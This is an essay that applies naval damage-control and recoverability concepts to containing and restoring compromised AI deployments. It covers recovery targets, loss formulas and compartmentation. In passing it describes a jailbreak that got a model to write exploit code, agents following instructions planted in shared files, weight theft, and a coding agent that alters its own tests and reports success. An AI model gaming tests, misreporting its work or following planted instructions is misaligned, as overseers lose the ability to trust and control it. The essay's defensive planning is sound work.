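# Recoverability in AI Incidents: What Naval Damage Control Suggests for Containing and Restoring Compromised Models

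## How navies divide ship survival, and what a compromised AI deployment is

Recoverability is a damaged warship's ability to stop the damage spreading and restore its functions within a set time. Naval engineers treat it as one of three parts of a ship's survivability. The other two are susceptibility, which is how likely an enemy is to hit the ship, and vulnerability, which is how much the ship immediately loses when hit. Damage control is the crew's organised work after a hit to put out fires, stop flooding, and reconnect power and water.

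Companies that run large AI models suffer attacks in which someone gets around a model's safeguards, breaks into the servers, or copies the model. Developers can try to make such attacks rare and to limit the immediate loss from each one. The question is whether they should also design for recovery as a separate goal, with its own targets, equipment and trained people, as navies do.

### One missile, three stages

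The threefold division is standard, though its wording varies. Ken Adams, a former US Navy surface warfare officer, gives the Navy's version in an article for the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC). It defines all three parts as capabilities: susceptibility is the ability to avoid or defeat an attack, vulnerability is the ability to withstand the initial damage and continue the ship's main missions, and recoverability is the ability to then take emergency action to contain the damage, save the ship and restore its ability to carry out those missions. *Naval Survivability and Susceptibility Reduction Study* (Loke, 2012) instead defines susceptibility and vulnerability as inabilities. In that usage, which is closer to ordinary English, a good ship has low susceptibility, low vulnerability and high recoverability.

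*On the Assessment of Survivability of Surface Combatants* (Ataseven and Yılmaz, 2019) plots a ship's working capacity against time, which is the easiest way to see the parts of survivability. Before a hit, the ship has full capacity and only susceptibility matters, meaning how strongly the ship reflects radar and how well it detects and suppresses threats. Blast and fragments from the hit reduce capacity sharply, and it may keep falling as fire and water reach more of the ship. The total drop measures vulnerability. Recoverability covers the next stage, when the crew halt the fall and restore capacity, ideally to a level at which the ship can still operate. The two stages overlap because crews usually start damage control while capacity is still falling.

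HMS Sheffield, a British destroyer lost in the Falklands War, went through every part of that curve except the climb. On 4 May 1982 two Argentine aircraft fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the British force, and one struck Sheffield, as the UK Defence Journal recounts. Susceptibility covers everything up to the hit, including human failings. The Royal Navy's board of inquiry found a long list of these, including a failure to raise the alarm, according to a 2017 Guardian report archived at News Sniffer.

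The missile's immediate damage belongs under vulnerability. It came through the starboard side and broke the firemain, the pipe system that carries seawater under pressure to the fire hoses. According to Dimmer and Woodfine's *Fire-Fighting & Damage Control in Surface Warships*, damage to the electrical supply and the forward generators also stopped two of the fixed fire pumps. Whether the warhead exploded is disputed.

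Recoverability failed because the crew could not restore water to the firemain. They tried to shut off the broken stretch of pipe and restart the remaining pumps, which might have worked, but thick black smoke had spread between the decks and they could not tell the isolation valves apart. Without the firemain, they had only portable pumps and could not attack the fire quickly. The crew abandoned ship after four hours, and Sheffield sank six days later. Twenty men died. Dimmer and Woodfine count the lack of water among the causes of the loss, and *Warship Survivability*, published in the Australian navy's bulletin Semaphore, attributes the loss to fire and smoke.

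In a contrasting case from the same bulletin, two mines exploded close to the American cruiser USS Princeton during the 1991 Gulf War and almost broke the ship in two. The crew had the combat system working again within 15 minutes, and Princeton stayed on air-defence duty for another 30 hours. The two ships differed in size and equipment, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that the initial damage does little to determine a ship's condition an hour later.

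### Why recoverability has a heading of its own

Some naval writers do not treat recovery as a separate category. Loke places damage control under vulnerability because it lowers the chance that a hit will kill the ship. Squires and Mattick, in *Survivability Technology for the 21st Century Warship*, also begin by treating recovery as half of vulnerability. That is reasonable enough for estimating the odds of losing a ship. Adams's figures for American ships in the Second World War also combine recovery with the rest of vulnerability, because damage reports record only whether the ship survived. Of 134 reports of serious damage to destroyers, 47 ended in loss, or 35 per cent; for battleships it was 2 of 22, or 9 per cent. Yet in 1942 the Navy logged about 71 damage reports per hundred battleships and only about 25 per hundred destroyers. A single survival rate would hide the fact that destroyers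 were hit less often but were less likely to survive a hit. Even Adams's two separate rates cannot show how many ships were saved by their crews rather than by the thickness of their hulls.

The rest of Squires and Mattick's paper gives a reason to treat recoverability separately. They find that reducing immediate damage is fairly straightforward, because designers have good tools for comparing the cost of each protective measure with its benefit. Recoverability is harder because a useful model would have to represent what people do in fire and smoke, and in 1998 they knew of no such model. Two decades later, Ataseven and Yılmaz gave much the same reason for its absence from the standard survivability formulas, which was the difficulty of modelling crew training. Measures are easy to cut when their benefit can't be quantified, and according to Semaphore, Sheffield's builders had looked for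 savings in firefighting and damage control.

Recovery depends first on people. Squires and Mattick show that on warships of the late 1970s and early 1980s, crew members took part in nearly every step. They confirmed alarms, stopped fans, closed hatches, plugged leaks and worked out by hand whether the ship would stay upright. Consistent with this reliance on crews, a US Navy training policy, *Surface Ship Survivability Training Requirements* (1995), defines survivability as a ship's capacity to absorb damage. Automation can take over some of the crew's work, but a hit can damage the automation too. This concern recurs in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Fitzgerald Proves Damage Control Exhausting*, written after the destroyer USS Fitzgerald's collision in 2017.

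Much of the equipment for recoverability serves no other purpose. After the Falklands, the Royal Navy brought in thermal cameras that see through smoke and planned luminous paint for the firemain valves. It also raised its allowance of breathing sets, with 36 recommended for a typical frigate. These changes might have helped Sheffield's crew find the right valve, but they would not have made the ship harder to hit or the hole in its side smaller.

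Recovery also has a time limit. Ataseven and Yılmaz give the example of a control room that has lost its cooling. The machines keep running for a while, but the crew must restore the cooling before the machines overheat and stop. Recovery targets specify a time because a later repair has to fix a worse problem.

The fullest breakdown of recoverability is in *Naval Autonomous Surface Vehicle Recoverability* (Bartlet and Savage, 2023), a conference paper by a fire-safety official at the UK Ministry of Defence and an engineer at the consultancy BMT. The paper divides recoverability into seven "pillars".

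| Part | What it covers | Typical work for a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Knowing the threat, the state of the ship and the likely repair times | Searching compartments, confirming alarms |
| Management | Setting priorities and coordinating people and resources | Updating incident boards, deciding what comes first |
| Containment | Keeping damage out of unaffected sections and isolating anything that could make it worse | Closing doors, vents and valves; cooling the walls around a fire |
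| Prosecution | Fighting the fire or flood inside the damaged zone | Using hoses, extinguishers and portable pumps |
| Recovery | Restoring some or all of a function within a specified time, mainly with what is on board | Repairing machinery, rerouting power |
| External assistance | Using help from other ships or from shore, and giving it | Joining another ship's damage control |
| Escape and evacuation | Moving people out of spaces in which they cannot survive, without losing the chain of command | Search and rescue |

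Only the part named "recovery" restores anything the ship has lost. The other parts cover finding out what happened, deciding what to do, calling for help, getting people out, and keeping the situation from getting worse. Bartlet and Savage ask how this changes on a ship with no crew. They drop escape and evacuation and keep nearly everything else. They doubt that a control system could learn every combination of damage in advance, so they want the ship to be able to consult a human commander when it meets a combination outside its training.

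### What a deployment is made of

A large AI model is stored as a very big file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Going back to an earlier version after something goes wrong is called a rollback.

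A deployment is the model in use, together with everything around it. A user or a customer's software sends a request to a server, a computer that has the model's weights loaded and uses them to compute an answer. Other programs check the requests and answers on the way. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes one kind, the safety classifier, which is a smaller AI system that looks for potentially harmful requests or outputs and blocks the response. According to an Anthropic help page, these checks run on every request to Fable 5, and a blocked request may go to a less capable model instead.

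Many models now also work as agents, meaning that software around the model carries out what it writes, for instance by running commands, editing files or sending messages. An agent needs credentials to do this, which are the passwords and digital keys that give access to other systems. The developer's engineers also have credentials, which may let them change the classifiers or replace the weights. How much a mistake or an intruder can affect depends largely on which of these credentials are accessible.

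A deployment can be compromised even when its underlying model is not. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. The two share one underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reported, but have different safeguards. A broken classifier on Fable 5 would therefore not affect Mythos 5, while a fault in the shared weights would be present in both.

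### Four kinds of compromise

A deployment is compromised when the developer loses control of its safeguards, its servers, the model's behaviour or the weights. A real incident can involve more than one of these, but each calls for a different repair.

Bypassed safeguards are the mildest case for recovery. Within days of Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers found a way of prompting the model, a "jailbreak", that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and in one instance to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with an order barring foreign nationals from both models. The order arrived on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. It then made the repair in the layer around the model,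 training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic regards the bypass as minor, since weaker models could find the same flaws.

Suppose instead that an intruder steals an engineer's access key. The intruder might turn the classifiers off, read customers' conversations or make the servers load a different checkpoint. The model itself may be sound, but the developer's commands and logs run through the same machines, so the developer can't rely on their output. Smoke over a ship's isolation valves creates a similar problem by obstructing the controls the crew needs to contain the damage.

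Sometimes the fault is in the model. A coding agent might alter the tests it is supposed to pass and then report success, or tampered training data might lead it to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Restarting the servers does not fix the fault, because they load the same weights again. Restoring an earlier checkpoint helps only if it predates the fault.

Finally, an intruder or a disloyal employee may copy the weights onto machines elsewhere. The copy runs without the developer's classifiers, and whoever holds it can train it further. The developer's own service may keep working normally, so a curve like the one for Sheffield would show no drop. Navies also worry about losing technology this way. Bartlet and Savage suggest that a crippled uncrewed ship might need to be scuttled remotely to keep others from getting its weapons and restricted equipment. But a ship is a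 single object, while a developer that deletes its own weights leaves the stolen copy intact.

Bypassed safeguards and an untrustworthy model leave the developer in control of every copy, provided that nobody has also taken the weights. The developer can stop the model, change it and start it again. A takeover of servers or credentials is the doubtful case, because control of every copy survives only if the intruder took none, and the evidence for that may sit on machines the intruder could alter. Once someone has copied the weights, that control is gone. (Developers that publish their weights for download never had it.)

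Prevention will not remove the need for recovery. Ataseven and Yılmaz think a warship cannot escape detection by modern sensors and weapons, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It is still unclear how much effort developers should put into the incidents they can recover from, given that only prevention can address the theft of weights.

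## Setting a recovery target before anything goes wrong

A developer can't judge how much to spend on recovery until it has defined recovery. A usable target has four parts: a function, the level to which responders must restore it, the time they have, and the damage they start from. A company that runs an AI model might set this target, with invented figures: after an intruder has misused one engineer's access key, the company will answer at least half its normal volume of requests, with every safety classifier working, within 24 hours. The target needs all four parts. If it left out the damage, for instance, nobody could say whether a 30-hour recovery from the loss of a whole data centre was a failure.

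### Level, damage and time

Naval engineers already have wording that could define a recovery target. Liwång and Jonsson (2015), in *Comparison between different survivability measures on a generic frigate*, define four levels by the minimum a ship must have left. At the first level, the ship can rescue its people and avoid total loss, which requires half the pumps, half the life rafts and three quarters of the crew. The second adds mobility, which requires half the propulsion, half the rudder capacity and half the main or emergency power. The third adds self-defence. At the fourth, the ship can fight, with all its command and communications equipment but only half its weapons. Their calculations cover the first ten seconds after a hit, before fire has spread, but the same minimums would serve as targets for a crew some hours later. A crew can check these minimums by counting what is left,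 which it could not do with a target such as "degraded but operational".

The recovery target should depend on how severe the damage is. *Modeling & Simulation Not Only for Naval Combatants* (Marine Link, 2016), by the engineer Maggie Nate, describes simulated attacks on a 6,000-ton hospital and training ship. After the weakest hits, the ship still had to be able to carry out its full mission. After stronger hits, it had to return to port under its own power, and after the strongest, it only had to stay afloat.

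The results in Nate's study also depended on how a requirement was defined. One requirement was that fire stay inside the zone of primary damage. The analysts first counted only the compartments that the weapon had struck or blown open, then switched to the larger fire zone used in passenger-ship rules. The ship's performance rose by nearly 10 per cent, although the ship itself had not changed. The larger zone may well be right for a hospital ship. An AI company that waits until after an incident to define "restored" can likewise choose whether it means that the model answers requests again, that the classifiers also work, or that agents can use their tools.

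The same simulations provide a basis for the time limit. Fire took about five minutes on average to spread beyond the first compartment, so a fire party that needs ten minutes to arrive is too late to meet that target, however skilled it is.

Computer-security guidance divides the time into several limits. CMS's *DR Capability Considerations*, the disaster-recovery guidance of the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, has four:

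- The recovery time objective is the longest a system can stay unavailable before the effect on other systems and on the organisation's work becomes unacceptable.
- The work recovery time is the allowance for checking that the restored system and its data are intact.
- The maximum tolerable downtime is the total outage that the system's owner will accept. It has to cover both the restoring and the checking.
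- The recovery point objective concerns data and runs backwards from the incident. It is the age of the most recent copy that the organisation could restore. A company that backs up every midnight and loses its system at five in the afternoon has lost 17 hours of work.

If a company can tolerate 24 hours without a model and needs 10 of those hours to check the restored version, its engineers have 14 hours to restore it. The time needed for checking is easy to underestimate. A power cut gives no reason to doubt the backups, but if an intruder was inside for three weeks, every backup from that period is suspect and the recovery point has to be before the break-in. Going back that far may lose little of the model's weights, because they change only when the developer updates them. It would lose much more of the customers' records and their agents' unfinished work, which change all the time.

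Shorter recovery time limits cost more to meet. CMS sorts its systems into tiers by recovery time objective. The fastest tier has an objective of under a day and uses duplicate equipment that takes over automatically. The slowest has an objective of 30 days or more, with no backup hardware and the data stored on tape off-site. The fastest arrangement is a complete second site kept synchronized with the first. It suits fires and power failures better than break-ins, because it would also copy an intruder's changes.

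### What comes first

A damaged ship needs more repairs than its crew can make at once, so navies set an order of priority, traditionally float, move and fight. Clements and Kneebone's *Integrated Damage Surveillance and Damage Control* gives this as the Royal Navy's order and adds that the captain may change it for a limited time, for example by diverting electrical power from the fire pumps to the weapons. MacDonald's *Subdivision, Stability & Survivability* calls floating the essential prerequisite.

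Not everyone in the Royal Navy accepted that order. Dimmer and Woodfine, in papers from 1983 and 1984, defend "fight, float, move" because a warship must be able to fight to be of any use to the fleet and must float before it can move. Captain David Landon of the Australian navy thinks the order should depend on the mission. A ship protecting another from submarines would fight, move and float, in that order, while a damaged ship returning to port would float, move and fight. Landon argued that Australian ships should go back to these three words in place of their detailed charts of systems, which meant little to a sailor in a passageway.

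Bartlet and Savage sort functions by what happens when they fail. This gives three classes:

- Loss of the function could immediately endanger third parties. Every vessel must be able to recover these functions.
- Loss of the function could immediately end the mission. The ship needs to recover these as far as its role requires.
- Loss of the function would cause danger or hamper the mission only later. Designers weigh the cost of recovering these against the benefit.

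The same function can rank differently for safety and for the mission. On a crewless ship, Bartlet and Savage give fire extinguishing a moderate priority for safety and a high one for the mission. They give outside communications a high priority for safety and a moderate one for the mission, because people elsewhere need to know where a damaged ship is and what it is doing. They require spare equipment for any safety function the ship can't recover in time.

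An equivalent list for an AI provider might look like this. The times are illustrative.

| If the function fails | Functions | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Others are in danger at once | Stopping the model and its agents; withdrawing credentials; blocking copies of the weights; safety classifiers | Minutes, or the model stays off |
| The service ends | Servers that answer requests; a model version the developer trusts; customer log-in | Hours to a few days, starting with part of normal capacity |
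| The harm comes later | Training new models; billing; usage statistics | Days to weeks, depending on cost |

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) supports much of the first row. It is voluntary guidance from three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, on AI agents that act outside their instructions. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The agencies want developers to be able to block, contain or terminate agents quickly, and to watch the channels through which weights could be copied or a model run without monitoring. The only practice they list under "Recover" is to verify and strengthen containment before the agents resume work.

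The first row of the table has no equivalent of propulsion. Bartlet and Savage put propulsion in their top class because a drifting ship endangers others, but a stopped model usually doesn't. An AI provider can often protect other people by switching the model off, so the ability to do that is probably the nearest equivalent of "float". But the partners that use Anthropic's Mythos 5 for defensive security work, for example, might need it most while they are under attack, and one of them could reasonably want the service back before every repair is complete. Restoring it early would be much like taking power from the fire pumps, and it is easier to decide beforehand which customers could ask for that.

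### What recovery adds to the odds

Liwång and Jonsson give a formula for a ship's chance of surviving an encounter. With its symbols written out, it is:

**P(survive) = 1 − P(hit) × P(disabled if hit) × (1 − P(recovered if disabled))**

A ship is lost only if the enemy hits it, the hit disables it and the crew fail to restore it in the time available. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a hit is 0.5, the chance that a hit disables the ship is 0.4, and the chance that the crew then fail to restore it is 0.5. The chance of loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.1, so the chance of survival is 0.9. If the crew could never restore a disabled ship, the last factor would be 1 and the chance of survival would be 0.8.

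Halving any one of the three factors halves the chance of loss if the other two stay the same, so a designer could start with whichever is cheapest to halve. But changing one factor can affect another. For example, Liwång and Jonsson note that placing a ship's engines far apart, so that one hit can't stop them all, will probably make the ship larger, which may make it easier to detect on radar.

The benefit of recovery also depends on the chance of a hit. In the example, recovery adds 0.1 to the ship's chance of survival. If the chance of a hit were 0.02, it would add only 0.004, and Nate concedes in Marine Link that a minimal chance of being hit may often outweigh the case for heavy and expensive survivability features. Fassnacht (1979) answered this for the US Navy in *A Top Level Flow Chart for Surface Ship Combat Survivability Assessment*, arguing that a navy must sooner or later engage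 its enemy and that an attack is then almost certain. Sometimes the crew will be unprepared or outnumbered, or their equipment will be out of order, and damage will be almost certain too. If the chance of a hit is 1, the crew in the example raise the ship's chance of survival from 0.6 to 0.8.

The formula accounts for how long recovery takes only through its definition of "recovered". Fassnacht thought a probability of loss was the wrong measure for everything after the hit and proposed measuring the ship's readiness for its missions over time. This would distinguish a ship that is ready again in an hour, and can fight that afternoon, from one that takes a week, though both have recovered.

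### Counting a year's losses

Time matters even more to an AI provider, which may have several incidents a year and outlast all of them. The chance of losing the service for good tells it little. The expected loss over a year is more useful:

**yearly loss = n × (cT + U)**

Here n is the number of incidents in a year, c is the cost of each hour without the service, T is the hours needed to restore it, and U is the irrecoverable loss from each incident, meaning harm that the developer cannot later undo. The terms match the aims of *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), published by NIST, the US standards agency. Those aims include reducing the number and impact of incidents and making recovery more effective.

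In the following illustration there are four incidents a year, each hour of downtime costs 1 unit, and restoring the service takes 48 hours.

| | No irrecoverable loss (U = 0) | Large irrecoverable loss (U = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 192 | 2,192 |
| Half the restoration time (T = 24) | 96 | 2,096 |
| Half the incidents (n = 2) | 96 | 1,096 |

When everything is recoverable, halving the restoration time reduces total harm by 50 per cent, as does halving the number of incidents. When each incident also does permanent harm equivalent to 500 hours of downtime, halving the number of incidents still reduces the total by 50 per cent, but halving the restoration time reduces it by only about 4 per cent. Copied weights fall under the second case, because the developer can't call the copies back.

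A real year would probably contain a mixture. If one of the four incidents has a U of 500 and the others have a U of 0, the total is 692. Halving the restoration time for all four saves 96, or 14 per cent, while preventing the one bad incident saves 548, or 79 per cent. This is a reason for a developer to concentrate its prevention effort on the weights and anything else it can't get back, and to rely more on recovery for outages and for bypassed safeguards that have done little harm.

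U can also grow during an incident. An intruder who is reading customers' conversations does more permanent harm every hour, so stopping the intruder sooner reduces U even if the service takes just as long to restore.

The calculation leaves out the cost of each measure and the possibility that a hurried restoration will bring the fault back, adding another incident to n. Fassnacht refused to combine the stages of survivability into a single score, because commanders would not believe it, and left the final choice to the officers who would have to live with it. The yearly loss deserves similar caution, because it is useful for seeing which term dominates but much less useful as a forecast.

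### Whether a recovery plan excuses weak prevention

A developer that knows it can restore a model quickly might test it less carefully or release it sooner. Navies have had a similar argument, most recently over the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast American warship for coastal waters. In an opinion piece, Steven Wills called small warships "historically unsurvivable in combat" because they have less spare buoyancy and suffer more from fire and smoke. Other writers cited damage reports from the Second World War in response.

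In the discussion on CIMSEC, one participant complained that people who fixate on what happens after a hit, and ignore the chance of being hit, will undervalue small ships. The same objection can be made to recovery planning for AI incidents. Another participant pointed out that modern small ships have far fewer people for damage control, and that their electronics are harder to restore than older weapons were.

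As a rough check, I multiplied the rate of damage in 1942 by the share of damaged ships that were lost, using Ken Adams's figures in CIMSEC. This gives about 6 losses per hundred battleships and about 9 per hundred destroyers, though the loss shares come from reports up to 1944, so the two rates don't cover quite the same period. Destroyers were only about a third more likely to be lost, because their lower rate of damage made up for most of their weakness once hit. Adams concludes that small warships are less survivable but not unsurvivable.

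That is a good result for prevention, but Adams attributes the destroyers' luck to their large numbers and lower value as targets. A leading AI developer can't count on either, because its models, like the battleships, are few and valuable.

The yearly-loss formula gives an idea of how many extra incidents a faster recovery could offset. In the example with no irrecoverable loss, a developer that halves its restoration time could let incidents double from 4 a year to 8 without increasing its yearly loss. With a U of 500, it could let them rise only from 4 to about 4.2. So the objection is partly right. A developer that relaxes its defences because it can restore service quickly may break even on simple outages, at least by its own accounts, but it will lose badly on anything it can't undo.

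Prevention will never be complete. NIST's *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (2026), a draft guide for manufacturers, therefore calls for a recovery plan as well as layered defences. William O'Neil, a retired US Navy reserve captain, argued in 1991 that ships would increasingly have to survive by destroying their attackers first. Even he thought that money for well-designed firefighting systems had usually been well spent. He also observed that a navy could keep its ships safe by leaving them tied to the quay. Similarly, an AI developer could keep a model safe by never releasing it.

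There is also some evidence that organisations err in the opposite direction and neglect recovery. *Navy Ships* (2021), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reported that the Navy had no established doctrine for repairing battle damage and that it was unclear who would command the work. Guidance for AI is also at an early stage. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft lists recovery as one of its six functions but gives references instead of specific instructions. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents as future work.

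Developers can help guard against neglecting prevention in favor of recovery by reporting the number of incidents and the restoration time separately, so that a good figure for one can't hide a bad figure for the other. Outsiders can check this only if the developer publishes both. A general uptime percentage wouldn't be enough, because it averages over every kind of outage and doesn't limit how long a compromised model may stay off.

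*Recovery Planning* (2026), from FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for the cloud services it uses, requires providers to define their recovery time and recovery point objectives, keep them under review and test whether they can meet them. It doesn't require them to publish the figures, so a provider could comply without telling its customers how long a restoration should take. The public can see how long past restorations took. Anthropic's Fable 5 was off for 19 days in June 2026, which would put it in the third of CMS's four tiers. But a government order had stopped it, so the outage is weak evidence of how quickly Anthropic could restore a model after a break-in.

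## Dividing a deployment so that damage stays local

The time needed to restore a deployment depends heavily on how far the damage has spread. Shipbuilders limit that spread with bulkheads, the vertical walls that split a hull into watertight compartments. The U.S. Navy's *Damage Control*, a training chapter for sailors, calls this compartmentation and credits it with slowing fire and toxic gas as well as water. An AI developer can split up its servers, credentials and agents similarly. But people have to work on both sides of any wall, so it needs openings, and damage can spread through those.

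### How much of a hull can flood

Designers space the bulkheads so that the ship will stay afloat with a certain length of its hull open to the sea. Ataseven and Yılmaz set out the American rules. A ship shorter than 100 feet must stay afloat with any one compartment flooded, and a ship of 100 to 300 feet with two flooded. A longer ship must survive damage along 15 per cent of its waterline. These rules draw on a 1947 US Navy study of 24 ships that had survived weapon hits in the Second World War. They also require that the damaged ship lean no more than 15 degrees, because crews in that war began to abandon ship at about that angle, with or without orders.

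All of this assumes that the water stays between the bulkheads on either side of the hole, but in progressive flooding it spreads further. The flooded end of the ship sinks until a hatch or ventilation opening goes under water, and the sea runs through it into an undamaged compartment. The ship then sinks lower, and the next opening goes under. The rules for Norway's frigates, reproduced in the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Stability calculations carried out by the NSIA* (2022), therefore require the final waterline to be at least 30 centimetres below any such opening. They also require that pipes and ducts in the damaged area not carry water beyond it.

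Doors are the hardest openings to manage because the crew use them all day. The US Navy marks most doors, hatches and valves with a letter and has three standard settings:

| Condition | What the crew close | When they set it |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray | Fittings marked X | In port during working hours, with no threat from an enemy or the weather |
| Yoke | Fittings marked X or Y | At sea, and in port in wartime |
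| Zebra | Fittings marked X, Y or Z | At battle stations, after a collision, or to confine a fire or flood |

Each step makes the ship more watertight and harder to move around in. During long periods at battle stations, the captain can let the crew open certain Zebra fittings to fetch food or reach the toilets, but someone must stand guard, ready to close them. A few valves, marked W for William, stay open in all three conditions because the ship needs them to move and to fight fires. A sailor who wants to open something that should be closed must ask first and log it, so the officers know how much protection the ship has lost. Another log lists the fittings that don't work.

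### The loss of Helge Ingstad

Just after four in the morning on 8 November 2018, the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad collided with a tanker in the Hjeltefjord, on Norway's west coast, and the tanker tore open 46 metres of the frigate's side. According to the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Part two report on the collision between the frigate HNoMS 'Helge Ingstad'* (2021), the frigate ran aground ten minutes later, and forty minutes after that the captain ordered the crew to evacuate. All 137 people aboard survived, but the ship sank.

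The frigate had 13 watertight compartments, and its designers had planned for 18.2 metres of damage, which could breach as many as three of them. The tanker damaged two and a half times that length. Even so, the investigators calculate that the ship would have stayed afloat if the crew had closed every door and hatch that could still be closed.

They calculated this in rounds, first treating the five compartments along the gash as flooded, then working out how the ship would sit in the water and which openings would be submerged. For the next round, they added the spaces behind those openings and calculated again. With the doors and hatches as the crew had left them, water spread into the compartments at both ends of the damaged area, and the ship capsized in the third round. With everything closed, no new openings went under water in the third round, and the ship stayed afloat, though it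 leaned at about 35 degrees, far beyond the usual limit.

One of the openings was a hollow section of propeller shaft, with a bore of 185 millimetres, that ran unsealed from a generator room through an engine room to the gear room. When the generator room flooded, water ran through the shaft into the gear room. The senior engineer saw the water on a camera and could not understand how it got there, because the gear room was outside the damaged area. This flooding contributed to the decision to prepare to abandon ship.

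In 2013–14, steam from a compressor had already set off alarms in both rooms, and a smoke test had shown that it was passing through the shaft. Damage control officers from different crews emailed one another about the problem, but the investigators found no record of it in the navy's fault-reporting system.

Early reports focused on design. *Navy Times' Early report blames confused watchstanders, possible design flaws for Norway's sunken frigate (2018)* described a preliminary finding that progressive flooding had sunk the ship, and a warning that other ships from the same Spanish builder might share its problems. Later calculations shifted that emphasis, because in them the frigate still capsizes with the shafts sealed if the doors and hatches are left open, but floats with the shafts open if everything else is closed.

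The doors and hatches were open largely because closing them hindered the crew. Norway's frigates have settings much like the American ones, called X-ray, Yankee and Zulu. Under the written rules, a ship goes to Zulu automatically when the general alarm sounds, but frigate crews normally stayed in Yankee so that they could carry equipment to the damage quickly. The crew of Helge Ingstad then ran the hoses and cables of portable pumps through doors and hatches, which made them harder to close. The investigators think those pumps were too small to control the flooding anyway. Two hours after the collision, the last officers on board discussed closing the hatches and decided it was too dangerous to go below.

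The ship's services had weak boundaries too. The crew could run the two main electrical switchboards separately or joined. After a blackout on another frigate in 2015, crews had orders to keep them separate. Helge Ingstad was sailing with them joined, which the navy's inquiry found was an important cause of the brief blackout after the collision. The fixed pumps drew water through a line that connected compartments along the ship. Three valves on that line let in air, so the pumps never built enough suction. The control panel wrongly showed one of them as closed.

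### Boundaries inside an AI deployment

*The Vital Function Concept in the Design of Naval Ships* (Looser, 1977) lists questions for designers to ask about each system on a ship, including whether the crew can cut the damaged parts off from the undamaged parts and whether the system endangers other systems. Both questions apply to each boundary an AI developer might use.

With separate credentials, each program gets its own short-lived digital key that opens only what the program needs. An intruder who steals the key gets only that program's access. But a central identity system has to issue these keys, and whoever controls it can issue a new one for anything. An administrator account that works everywhere is just as dangerous.

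Engineers can divide a deployment into clusters, which are groups of servers managed as one, and use firewalls to stop the servers in one cluster from connecting to those in another. But nearly all of the servers need to install software, and they often fetch it from a single package service, an internal store of ready-made code. The firewalls have to let that traffic through, so an intruder who controls the package service can send tampered code to every cluster that uses it. One of the incidents of 2026 involved a shared service in OpenAI's research systems.

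A software bulkhead, in the narrow sense, is a separate pool of connections that a program sets aside for each service it calls. If the billing service hangs, the requests waiting for it fill only their own pool, leaving the safety classifiers' pool free. This helps keep an overload from spreading but does little against an intruder, because anyone who controls the program controls all its pools.

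*What is a cell-based architecture?*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, traces the idea to ships and applies it to whole services by dividing them into cells. Each cell is a complete copy of the service that handles some of the requests and shares no working data with the other cells. In AWS's example of a service with ten cells, a failure in one cell, such as a bad software update, leaves 90 per cent of requests unaffected.

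The cells still share a routing layer, which sends each request to the right cell. They may also share a control plane, the part of a system that engineers use to change its settings. AWS's *Control plane and data plane* explains that the company separates the control plane from the data plane, which does the everyday work. That separation is useful, but an intruder in a shared control plane could still change every cell.

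AWS recommends cells as protection against software bugs, failed updates and overload. Unlike these faults, an intruder would look for a way into the next cell. Cells that are exact copies also have the same flaws, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the others. This is especially true of jailbreaks, because a prompt that gets past the classifiers in one cell will also work in every other cell that runs the same model and classifiers.

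The developer can run each agent's task in a temporary virtual machine (a simulated computer), give the agent credentials for that task only, and delete the machine when the task ends. But the agent's work has to leave the machine to be useful, perhaps as code in a shared repository or notes for the next agent. If an attacker has planted instructions in those files, another agent may read and follow them. The virtual machines on one server also depend on the same software to keep them apart, and a flaw in it could let an agent out.

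**A separate key for each model's weights.** If the developer encrypts each model's checkpoints with a different key, stealing one key exposes only one model. But all the models still share the service that manages the keys. A server also has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder with full control of that server may be able to copy them from its memory without the key.

Cells can make weights harder to protect, because twenty cells that serve the same model need at least twenty copies of it, and stealing any one of them is enough. Keeping fewer copies and limiting how much data can leave each server protects weights better.

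Shared services are easy to overlook because each part of a system can look complete. Czop, van Megen and Droste (2024), in *Capability driven vulnerability analysis of a naval combatant*, describe an imaginary ship with two sets of generators in different places, each with its own cooling circuit. Both circuits need fresh water, and the two pumps that supply it are in one room halfway between the generators, so one hit there blacks out the whole ship. Two data centres that depend on one login service have the same weakness.

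To find such dependencies, Czop and colleagues start with something the damaged ship must still be able to do, such as fight a fire, and trace every system it requires. An AI developer could do the same for "stop every agent". If the stop command needs the login service, and that service runs in a cell that an intruder has taken over, the intruder may be able to block the command across the whole deployment.

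### How far one compromise reaches

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 workloads (separate programs or tasks) that all use the same credential. An intruder who steals it can reach all 1,000. If the developer divides the workloads into 20 cells of 50 and gives each cell its own credential, an intruder who steals one credential can reach only 50.

That holds only if nothing crosses between cells. Suppose instead that the intruder has a 10 per cent chance of reaching each of the other 19 cells through a shared service. The expected number of cells reached is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, which makes 145 workloads. For N workloads in cells of s, with a chance p of reaching each other cell, the general formula is:

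**expected workloads exposed = s + p × (N − s)**

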